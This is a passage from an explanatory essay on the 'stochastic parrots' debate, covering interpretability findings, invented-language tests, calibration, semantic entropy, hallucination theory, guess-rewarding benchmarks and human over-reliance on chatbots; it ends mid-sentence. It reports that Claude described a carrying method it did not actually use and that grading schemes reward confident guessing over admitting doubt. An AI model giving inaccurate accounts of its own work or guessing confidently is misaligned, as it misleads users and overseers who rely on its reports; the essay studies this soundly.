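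In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how internal features of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, affected one another as it produced an answer. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features connected with Texas before it produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it produced "Sacramento". In another test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before it began the second line, and when the researchers suppressed them, it ended the line with "habit" instead. Piantadosi and Hill had guessed in 2022 that models plan in some implicit way, and this result is an example of such planning.

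The same research gives reasons for caution. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, which is how people usually explain addition but not the method it had used. The tracing gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Claude had also gone through post-training, so its Texas features cannot show what text prediction alone achieves.

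### Invented languages with no examples

In September 2026, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues at the University of Vermont published *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, which used models' behaviour to test whether they rely only on surface statistics. The team described invented languages to the models in ordinary English, without giving any examples of correct answers. The rules required output that is very unlikely in normal text, so a model that followed familiar patterns would break them. The team tested GPT-4o, Qwen with and without its step-by-step "thinking" mode, OLMo, and a Llama base model, collecting 50 outputs per rule from each of these five settings.

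In one group of tasks using rare letter pairs, the models wrote an ordinary English story, an ordinary story after a prompt that listed the pairs, or a story in a language built from the pairs. If models merely echoed their prompts, the last two stories should have looked alike. For GPT-4o, the rare pairs made up a median of 0.2% of letter pairs in the ordinary story written after the list and 57% in the invented-language story. Llama's results for those two stories were statistically indistinguishable. In another group of tasks, models had to add an irrelevant second verb to each verb. When the instructions also said that the second verb should be unrelated in meaning, the two verbs became less similar in all five settings.

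The hardest tasks were translations between two invented languages. In the first, the ending -qw marked the past, -jx the present and -kz the future. In the second, -jx marked the past, -kz the present and -qw the future, so copying -qw from a past-tense verb would have moved the event into the future. All five settings produced answers closer to the correct ones than random strings were. A second translation task required an answer made mostly of numbers and punctuation, with no characters in common with the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen with thinking had a median similarity to the answer key of 0.65 and sometimes matched it exactly. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

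Zimmerman and colleagues claim to have refuted only the view that relatively superficial regularities, such as which tokens tend to occur together, explain everything that models do. They do not claim that models reason or understand as people do. Llama, the only model close to pure text prediction, gave the weakest evidence of following the rules, a pattern that favours Bender and Koller. It did shift its verbs in the requested direction and beat random strings on the easier translation, but the clearest successes came from models with further training. The team did not choose the five settings for a controlled comparison, so other differences between them may explain the gap.

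### Failures that people would not make

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), named after the fake villages said to have impressed Catherine the Great, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues studied models that could explain a concept but failed to apply it. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word did not rhyme. Across 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, seven models gave correct definitions 94% of the time. But when asked whether something was an example of a concept they had just defined, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for guessing.

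Teachers ask for definitions because a student who can define a rhyme scheme correctly can usually use it. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that such questions test a machine's understanding only if the machine misunderstands things in the ways people do. Their error rates come from models of early 2025, but this argument does not depend on them. It also counts against a simple yes or no answer on whether a system understands, since a system may represent a concept well enough to explain it but fail to use that representation in the next task. Claude showed the reverse when it added correctly but gave a wrong explanation of how it had done so.

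### The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

The hardest case for the surface-statistics reading is the AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). A unique game is a puzzle on a network of points. The player gives each point one of a fixed set of colours, and each link has a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, the player can easily find it by trying each colour at one point and following the links. The conjecture concerns puzzles that are only nearly solvable. For example, it implies that with enough colours it is NP-hard to tell networks where 99% of the rules can hold together from networks where no more than 1% can. NP-hard problems are at least as difficult as a huge class of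 problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The result implies that, for many practical optimisation problems, finding even slightly better approximations than the standard ones is also NP-hard.

The model cannot have copied the proof, because there was none to copy. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. OpenAI also released a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step and rejects the whole proof if one fails, so it is not enough for a proof to look right. Writing a long proof that passes requires keeping track of what each symbol stands for and what has already been established about it. Blind guessing would not find one, even with a checker to reject bad attempts, because there are far too many possible attempts.

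Someone could still call all this statistics by counting whatever the network computes to write valid proofs as a statistical pattern, but the term would then no longer distinguish a parrot from Moshkovitz. Zimmerman and colleagues observe that almost everything is pattern matching if patterns can be as abstract as one likes.

Bender and Koller's own standard strengthens the case. For programming languages, they equate meaning with what a program does when it runs, and they say a system that has learned this meaning can execute code. Lean is also a formal language with exact rules, and a system that can write a valid new proof in it has a good claim to have learned what its expressions mean. They also allow intents to be about abstract worlds. However, the proof doesn't show whether the system understands words for physical objects, such as coconuts. Mathematical objects are the best case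 for conceptual role theory, since their relations to one another are nearly all there is to know about them.

### Training that goes beyond form

Bender and Koller limited their 2020 argument to systems trained only to predict strings. They wrote that it does not apply to a model that also learns from data labelled for meaning, and that pairing text with photographs or other evidence of the world could teach a model meaning to the extent that the evidence contains it. They also conceded a gap in their Java example after others pointed it out. Public code includes unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input, so a learner equipped to recognise them would have partial grounding.

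Developers have since added this kind of evidence to training by using images and, in post-training, human ratings and tasks whose answers can be checked. Each of these links words to something different. Kempt and Lavie regard such training as the main difference between reasoning models and earlier ones. Cheng and Cotterell note that human ratings, unlike raw text, provide a signal about whether communication succeeded.

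| Added training | What it links text to | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Running code or checking proofs | The result of a computation | Physical objects and people's purposes |
| Human ratings | Whether a reader preferred the answer | Whether the answer is true |
| Images paired with text | How things look | How things feel and what people use them for |

The premise that models learn from form alone is therefore false for the leading assistants. The conclusion may still hold in part, because an image of a coconut shows a model what "coconut" refers to but not why an islander is writing about one. Image training also helps only if the model has access to the relevant image. In the subtitle experiment, the image-trained models had no access to the television scenes and gained nothing from their earlier training on pictures.

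### Bender's reply

In her 2026 lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender restated the octopus argument and insisted that "the meaning is not in the text". In one of her examples, someone wondering whether to take an umbrella asks if it is raining, hears "Yes" and concludes that the other person thinks they should take it. The other person replies, "I didn't say that." The listener can tell from the words that it is raining, but needs to reason further about people to work out what the speaker has committed to.

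She responds to evidence like the experiments above in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She writes that people who claim a model can reason are extrapolating from its scores on a finite set of tests. Without a theory of how the system gets its right answers, she argues, those claims are unsupported. The model may instead be reproducing the distribution of word forms, while the testers read reasoning into the result.

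This is a good reply to evidence from test scores, as the rhyme schemes and the sum of 36 and 59 both show. It is much weaker against Othello-GPT and the Dallas experiment, where researchers identified part of the mechanism, changed it and got the answer they expected from the change. It also applies poorly to the Unique Games proof, because Lean's check does not depend on a reader imagining a mind behind the text. And it is hard to reconcile with the octopus thought experiment, in which the octopus's failure to help with the bear was supposed to reveal that it had not learned meaning. If good performance does not show what produced it, we should be just as careful about inferring the cause of bad performance.

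Bender also writes that today's chatbots, though more complex than their predecessors, are at a fundamental level "only manipulating linguistic form". That fairly describes what goes in and out during a text conversation. But the two islanders also exchange only form through their cable, and they understand each other because of what they learned elsewhere. So the argument has to be about what a model has learned, which can't be determined from the format of its input and output.

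### Which readings of the parrot survive

If the critique means that models copy their training text, it has been refuted. Models had no examples of the invented languages to copy, and no proof of the Unique Games Conjecture existed.

The claim that language models learn only which forms follow which has been refuted as a general account of what they do. The most important evidence is Othello-GPT, which shows that learning to predict sequences can be enough to build a usable model of a small world, even without post-training. The stochastic parrots paper was therefore wrong to conclude from how language models are trained that they cannot have a model of the world. The claim still holds for some models on some tasks. OLMo and Llama made no progress with the language of numbers and punctuation, and a system can have the right representation and still fail to use it.

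Grounding and communicative intent need to be judged separately. A model that has seen only text still has no independent way to pick out a coconut, even if it knows a great deal about how coconuts relate to ropes and palm trees. Models trained on images or on the results of running code have some grounding, but how much has to be measured. The critique's claim that models lack communicative intent still stands. Claude's plan to end a line with "rabbit" is a goal for a sentence, which falls short of wanting a reader to know something, and no experiment described here tests for that kind of intent.

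The stochastic parrots critique can also be read as an objection to text that nobody is accountable for, and none of this evidence addresses that reading. The Unique Games proof comes with a Lean file that anyone can run to check it, so a mathematician doesn't need to trust the model or the company, but a patient who asks a chatbot about a drug dose gets no such file.

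## What a model's probabilities say about whether it is right

A patient with no proof to check could still use a warning that an answer is doubtful. A language model could probably base such a warning on the probability it computes for every token it writes, but it takes several steps to get from the probabilities of words to the probability that a claim is true.

### Likely sentences and likely facts

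People can word the same fact in many ways, and a model divides its probability among the wordings. Suppose someone asks when the library closes, and the model's possible answers have these invented probabilities:

| Answer | Closing time | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The library closes at five. | five | 0.30 |
| The library closes at six. | six | 0.20 |
| It shuts at 6 pm. | six | 0.15 |
| Closing time is six o'clock. | six | 0.10 |
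| All other answers | various | 0.25 |

The most probable single sentence gives five o'clock. But the three sentences that give six o'clock have a combined probability of 0.45, so six is the more probable answer. If the library closes at eight, both answers are wrong, and a reader could not tell this from the table.

A sentence's probability also depends on its length. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1, so a long true sentence usually has a much lower probability than a short false one. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) do so in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, but concede that the correction has little theoretical justification.

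A model can also predict text very well and still write falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, imagine a post about a woman called Alexa Wilkins, who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If a phone keyboard suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", that is a good prediction, because people often write posts like this. But if the same model makes up the whole post, the post is almost certainly false. It is probable because posts of its type are common, which is not evidence of what anyone ate.

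### Calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she predicts a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for her other percentages. The statistician Philip Dawid used this example in 1982. Similarly, about 30% of the answers that a calibrated language model gives with 30% confidence are correct.

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts N answers into groups by confidence and computes

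ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b, acc(b) is the share of them that are right, and conf(b) is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right, which is 75%. It gives another 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 24 right, which is exactly 60%. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, so on average its confidence is off by nine percentage points.

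A low ECE does not make a system useful. A forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, and so is a program that tosses a coin to answer true-or-false questions and reports 50% confidence each time.

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of different wordings because the answer is a single letter, so the probability of the token "B" is the probability the model gives to answer B. On one such test, OpenAI found that the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated and that post-training made its calibration worse.

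Post-training can have this effect without removing any knowledge. Suppose the base model gives B a probability of 0.6, and answers like this are right 60% of the time. If developers then reward the model for correct answers, always choosing B yields the most reward, so training pushes the probability of B towards 1. The answer is still right 60% of the time, but the probability now overstates this by up to 40 percentage points. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also blames human ratings, arguing that they reward confident responses whether or not they are correct.

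Chatbot users rarely see token probabilities, so the confidence a model states when asked matters more to them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of expert-level academic questions, asked models to state their confidence in every answer. On the text-only questions, GPT-4o got 2.3% right and had a calibration error of 88%. DeepSeek-R1 got 8.5% right, with an error of 73%. The test squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE, but errors this large still require high confidence in answers that are almost all wrong. The compilers rejected questions that leading models could already answer, which makes overconfidence look worse than it would on ordinary questions. Both models are also old by now.

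### Asking the same question ten times

Farquhar and colleagues get a more useful signal from a model by sampling its answer repeatedly. Their measure, semantic entropy, takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Their main experiments used ten, with nothing changed except the random numbers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are therefore the same answer to a question about France's capital. Another language model makes these judgements.
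3. Compute the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread among different meanings.

The formula for the last step is

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of meaning c. The full method calculates p(c) from the model's probabilities for the sampled sentences. A simpler version uses the share of the samples that fall into each group. It performs about as well, and outsiders can use it on a commercial model whose probabilities they cannot see.

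Suppose out of ten answers about the library, five mean six o'clock, three mean five o'clock and two mean eight o'clock. The semantic entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03 nats, the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms. If the model instead produces ten different wordings of "six o'clock", there is one group with a probability of 1, and the entropy is 0. A method that compared only the wording would count each of ten different sentences as one-tenth of the total and give an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, whether or not their meanings agreed.

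The method detects answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the model might answer differently if asked the same question again. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" only for these answers. For example, when they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

They tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with subjects including trivia, biology and school mathematics. They scored each method by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, and a perfect method scores 1. Semantic entropy scored 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on wording. Showing the model its own sampled answers and asking it whether the main one was true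 scored 0.698. The models therefore contained more information about their own reliability than direct questioning brought out.

The method sometimes raises false alarms. When a model was asked what year the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Both were right, but the method groups answers only if each implies the other, and "1998" does not imply "1 October 1998". It therefore put them in separate groups and flagged the answer as doubtful.

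### Errors that repeat

The more serious weakness is that a model can be consistently wrong. If a model repeated the wrong birth year from GPT-3's biography of Dmitry Utkin in all ten samples, the semantic entropy would be 0, the same as for ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help with mistakes that a model has learned from its training data or with systematic failures of reasoning.

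Two tests from late 2026 suggest that persistent errors are common, at least with images. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, all eight models failed the same 461 of 2,876 items in all three runs. This happened on 61.8% of the counting items. A model can fail three times with three different answers, so an agreement check could catch some of these failures. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tested 24 models on intuitive reasoning about images, also looked at the causes. On tasks where at least five models failed, a median of 80% of them failed for the same reason, such as missing a decisive detail. Checking an answer with a second company's model therefore gives less protection than it seems to.

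### Why base models make up birthdays

Kalai and Vempala offer a mathematical explanation for hallucinations about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other facts. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. A method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good uses these single mentions to estimate that about 200 in 1,000, or 20%, of further birthday statements from the same source would give a birthday that the training text did not contain.

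A base model imitates the source, so about 20% of its birthday statements should also be new. But it can't infer these dates from its training data, and only one of 365 possible dates is right for each person, so nearly all of the new statements will be false.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended this result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

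error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer only once, w is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. For s = 0.20, w = 364, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the lower limit is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. The original 2023 result was too loose to be useful for birthdays, because it subtracted 300 times the ratio of facts to falsehoods (300/364, or 0.82), which put the limit below zero.

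The 2025 paper also covers errors that have nothing to do with rare facts. Its central step is to turn a text generator into a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's error rate when generating text is then at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate on a test set of half valid and half false statements. So whatever makes statements hard to judge also makes them hard to generate correctly. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It was poorly equipped to count letters because its tokens are chunks of letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

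### What the theorem assumes

The 2023 version of the mathematics describes an idealised world in which the training text contains no falsehoods, each document states at most one fact, and nothing changes over time. Relaxing these assumptions would probably make errors more frequent. The mathematics also assumes that any statement missing from the training text is about as likely to be true as any other, though *Innovation* (2026) discusses a weaker version in which the chances may differ by a limited factor. Relaxing this assumption would probably make errors less frequent, because real facts are often less arbitrary. For example, a model that has never read about a particular French senator can still guess her nationality and first language.

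The result also does little to explain some notorious hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to make up references, because most published articles appear in several places, such as library indexes and their authors' web pages. They also find none for arithmetic errors, because a model can learn the rule. False references must have other causes, possibly including a limited capacity to store titles.

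Kalai and Vempala's title can easily mislead, because "calibrated" there refers to the text a model generates. A model is calibrated in this sense if the pieces of information it produces with a given probability turn up about as often in real text. This differs from being right 70% of the time when claiming 70% confidence. A model that answers "I don't know" about every unfamiliar birthday no longer imitates the source text, so it isn't calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, but its stated confidence can still be perfectly accurate. The theorem doesn't force developers to choose between accurate confidence percentages and fewer false statements.

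The theorem doesn't imply that hallucination is inevitable, either. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could use a database of answers and a calculator to build a system that never hallucinates, as long as it replies "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem explains why a base model makes things up, but not why assistants continue to do so after post-training, when developers are trying to stop them.

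### Tests that reward guessing

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of their argument published in *Nature* in May 2026, the same four researchers blame the way developers test models. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with 60% confidence in its best guess has an expected score of 0.6 points for answering and zero for admitting doubt, and guessing is still the better strategy at 1% confidence.

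If a wrong answer loses three points, the expected score for the same guess is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model should abstain. In general, if the penalty for an error is L, the model should answer only when its confidence is above L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Expected score for answering at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | above 50% | 0.2 |
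| 3 | above 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | above 90% | −3.0 |

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know." Developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model, and a version that guesses when uncertain can score higher than one that answers "I don't know."

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article with the same title as the preprint, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24% of questions, wrong on 75% and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and declined 52%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini higher, although it made nearly three times as many errors. If each right answer earned one point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score −51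 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4. GPT-5-thinking-mini was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

For the *Nature* article, the team tested a simple remedy on four leading models. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice, then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, the system gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains. Subtracting the published score with a one-point penalty from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers:

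| Model | Right, wrong, no answer | The same with the consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 28%, 1% | 61%, 9%, 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 44%, 7% | 42%, 14%, 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 47%, 4% | 36%, 15%, 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 30%, 33% | 34%, 20%, 46% |

The check removed many errors from every model but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. The share of errors that remained gives a rough idea of how often a model repeats a wrong answer. About a third of Gemini's errors remained, and about two-thirds of Claude's. Claude had already abstained on a third of the questions, so the errors it did make may have been ones it was more likely to repeat.

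Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. Under open rubrics, the consistency check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty they tried. When there was no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers and did not abstain. The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, which is worse than if they had never answered.

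### Objections to the argument about grading

The experiment shows that common tests would discourage a useful remedy. It doesn't show how much of today's hallucination results from grading, because nobody compared the same model trained under two grading schemes. The human ratings used in post-training may matter as much, if people prefer confident answers. Developers can also choose to accept a lower place on a leaderboard. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini, which scored two points lower on accuracy but made far fewer errors.

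Open rubrics have limits, some of which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. People who use chatbots rarely state how certain they want an answer to be. The right penalty for an error depends on the use, since a wrong capacity limit for a lift is worse than a made-up acronym. A choice between answering and abstaining also excludes hedged replies such as "I think it was in the spring, but check", which are often the most helpful. And a system that declines half of all questions sends people to other sources, which may be less reliable.

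### Error rates in 2026

Hallucination rates still vary widely between leading models. In May 2026, the website Live in the Future compared three of them using AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 50% and Claude Opus 4.7 36%. The rate is the proportion of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those on which it abstained. It therefore measures how often a model abstains when it lacks the correct answer, more than how many answers it gets right. If a model answered half of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 86% would mean 43 wrong answers and seven abstentions, while a rate of 36% would mean 18 wrong answers and 32 abstentions.

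Such tests use questions that are hard for people too. Errors on easy questions are harder to measure because the tests contain mistakes. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) re-examined benchmarks that models had supposedly mastered and found that, on most of them, mislabelled or badly written questions caused more than half of the apparent errors. Even after the researchers cleaned up the questions, almost every model still made simple mistakes on almost every benchmark.

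*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, Google, November 2026) tests how reliably models answer questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. The team ran the questions repeatedly on 18 models.

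On a single try, the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. But when they had to answer all four questions in a family correctly on all four runs, their average fell to 85.8%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%. The weakest model scored less than 20%.

The gap between the two measures shows how the errors are distributed. Each family has four questions, each run four times, for 16 answers. If errors occurred at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 right in only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of families. The top five did much better than that, so their errors must cluster on particular questions. But they did not fail those questions every time, since all five could solve every family given repeated tries. Sampling a model's answer several times can reveal intermittent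 errors like these.

About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. The results need some discounting as an estimate of everyday reliability, because the team kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts, and it favoured failures that people would find absurd. The exam shows that strong models still have weak spots on easy tasks, but it does not measure how often an ordinary user will encounter them.

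### Whether correct output is correct "just by chance"

Before the 2025 interview in which she attributed true output to chance, Bender had made the same point more strongly in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she told the audience that correct output is correct "just by chance" and that they might as well ask a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that displays one of 20 stock answers when shaken.

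The comparison is wrong if taken literally. A Magic 8 Ball's answer has no connection with the question, so the owner learns nothing by asking again. If language models worked like that, agreement among ten answers would not help to predict whether they were right, and semantic entropy would have scored 0.5 instead of 0.790. The base model of GPT-4 would not have been well calibrated either. Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, and many of these ask for a specific name or date that a random guess would almost never get right.

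Bender could reply that she meant that the training objective rewards likely text, so any truth in the output is a side effect. This fairly describes how a base model learns, but a side effect can be dependable. The mercury in a thermometer has no goal, but its reading is dependable because it rises and falls with the temperature. Similarly, for facts that appear many times in mostly accurate text, a model's output depends on what is true, because people would have written different text if the facts had been different.

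For other facts, a model is right only "by chance". If a birthday never appeared in the training text, a model that names a date has about one chance in 365 of being correct. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

When a model's answers are split, the one a user receives also depends on chance. Lin recommends distinguishing the distribution a model has learned from any single sample drawn from it. In the library example, anyone who samples the model often enough will find roughly the same split. But if the right answer is eight o'clock, which only two of the ten samples gave, a visitor who asks once has a 20% chance of hearing it.

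The evidence is against Bender's claim, in the same lecture, that retrieval would not help because "paper mache of good data is still paper mache". Farquhar and colleagues withheld the source passages for some of their questions because models that could use them made too few errors to study. If correct answers were only luck, giving a model the right passage would not have reduced its errors. A model can still misread a document, though, and retrieval can supply the wrong one.

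Bender's remark still points to a problem for the person reading the answer. Most chatbots show a user only one sample, so the user can't compare it with other samples and notice the disagreement that would show the model was guessing.

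## Why people rely on fluent text too much, or too little

A reader with only one answer on the screen has to judge it largely by how it reads. If the 2021 paper is right about readers, they will judge too generously, because they assume fluent text comes from someone who meant it and will answer for it. Researchers have since tested this by showing people a mix of right and wrong answers. Participants accepted many of the wrong answers but also rejected some of the right ones.

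### Trust and reliance

Reliance is behaviour, such as walking to the bus stop at the time a chatbot gave for the last bus. Trust is an attitude. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) divides it into trust beliefs, such as the belief that a system is competent, and trust intentions, or willingness to use the system. People can rely on something they don't trust, as a traveller might with the only timetable she has. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and depends on how good its answers are, whatever anyone thinks of them.

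In most experiments, overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, underreliance means rejecting a right one, and appropriate reliance means avoiding both mistakes. Nobody can meet that standard in daily life. A passenger who follows a timetable that is right 99% of the time will occasionally miss a bus, but is still sensible to follow it. A fairer standard is whether people rely on a system about as much as its accuracy warrants, and check more when a mistake would do more harm.

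Doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it are separate. A person can suspect an error and use the answer anyway, or check and miss the error. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that nearly all measured reliance, but few measured doubt directly. If people agree less often with a chatbot after a warning, they may have learned to spot its errors, or they may have become warier of everything it produces.

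### Imagining a mind and deferring to a machine

In 1966, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist with a few simple rules. If a user typed "You hate me", it could reply "What makes you think I hate you?" The word "everybody" could trigger "Who in particular are you thinking of?" The role suited the program, since a therapist who turns statements back into questions needs very little knowledge of the world. Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the rules to realise that the program understood nothing. Instead, his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it, and psychologists talked eagerly about using it to give more people therapy.

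The tendency to attribute understanding to software that produces fluent language is now called the ELIZA effect. Bender explains it by the habit, described in the 2021 paper, of reflexively imagining an author even when a text has none. The explanation is plausible, but the secretary's request for privacy is weak evidence for it, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary. ELIZA made no factual claims, so its users could imagine a mind behind it without being misinformed about anything.

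Automation bias is a tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves, even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, a driver may follow her satnav onto a visibly flooded road, even if she doesn't think it has a mind. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) cite work by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people followed AI advice that contradicted clear evidence, even though this left them and others worse off.

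The ELIZA effect and automation bias can both lead someone to accept a chatbot's mistake, but they call for different remedies. Making the text sound less human should weaken the ELIZA effect but do little about automation bias. Labeling the text as machine-written might even make someone defer to it more if they think machines are more reliable than people.

### Judging an answer by how it reads

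In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well readers can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. They recruited 301 people in the United States and gave each 40 questions, either academic multiple-choice or trivia. Participants read an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

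The researchers scored these estimates on the scale that Farquhar and colleagues used for semantic entropy, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but the participants scored only 0.59 or 0.60. The probabilities were a useful guide to which answers were doubtful, but little of that information reached the readers.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and the model's confidence level, in about nine words. Across all three models, participants trusted the long versions most, but scored 0.54 with them and 0.57 with the nine-word version, a difference too small to matter.

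Steyvers and colleagues chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. This makes readers look more overconfident than they would with ordinary questions. Their failure to tell good answers from bad is more worrying, and the choice of questions does less to explain it.

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated 56% of GPT-3's answers as highly accurate. Three groups of 100 people then judged a selection of answers. The first group tried to tell which came from a doctor and was right about half the time, no better than chance.

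The second group, who did not know who or what had written the answers, called 95% of the accurate GPT-3 answers valid, 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of the doctors'. Their average trustworthiness ratings, on a five-point scale, were 4.26, 4.06 and 3.85 respectively. The differences between the inaccurate answers and the doctors' were not statistically significant, so people trusted poor advice from GPT-3 about as much as advice from a doctor. Automation bias cannot explain this, because the participants had not been told that a machine was involved. Some of the doctors' answers were also hard to follow, including one about taping a football player's fingers that was full of typing errors.

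Shekar and colleagues' title claims more than the experiment can support. Their participants only imagined being the patient. The physicians who sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate knew that a machine had written them, which may have affected their judgments. In the same study, six other physicians who did not know the source saw no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3's answers and the doctors', while physicians who did know rated GPT-3's answers lower for accuracy, strength and completeness. Some of the "inaccurate" advice that the public trusted may therefore have been more accurate than the physicians who labeled it judged.

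### When people are free to check

In 2023, Kim and colleagues asked 404 participants eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Some saw answers from a fictional search engine, based on real output from Microsoft's Copilot, and others had no AI help. Half of the AI answers were wrong.

When the AI was right, participants who saw its answer were right 88.5% of the time, compared with 77.9% for those who didn't see it. When the AI was wrong, those figures were 33.0% and 64.7%. Most people could have found the correct answer if they had searched, but participants with AI help based only 19% of their answers on their own internet search, compared with 93% for those without it.

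A system that is wrong half the time is unusually bad, so the experiment doesn't show that people are better off without AI. The same figures suggest where the balance would lie. If p is the share of questions the AI gets right, and people go on behaving in the same way, its help does no net harm when

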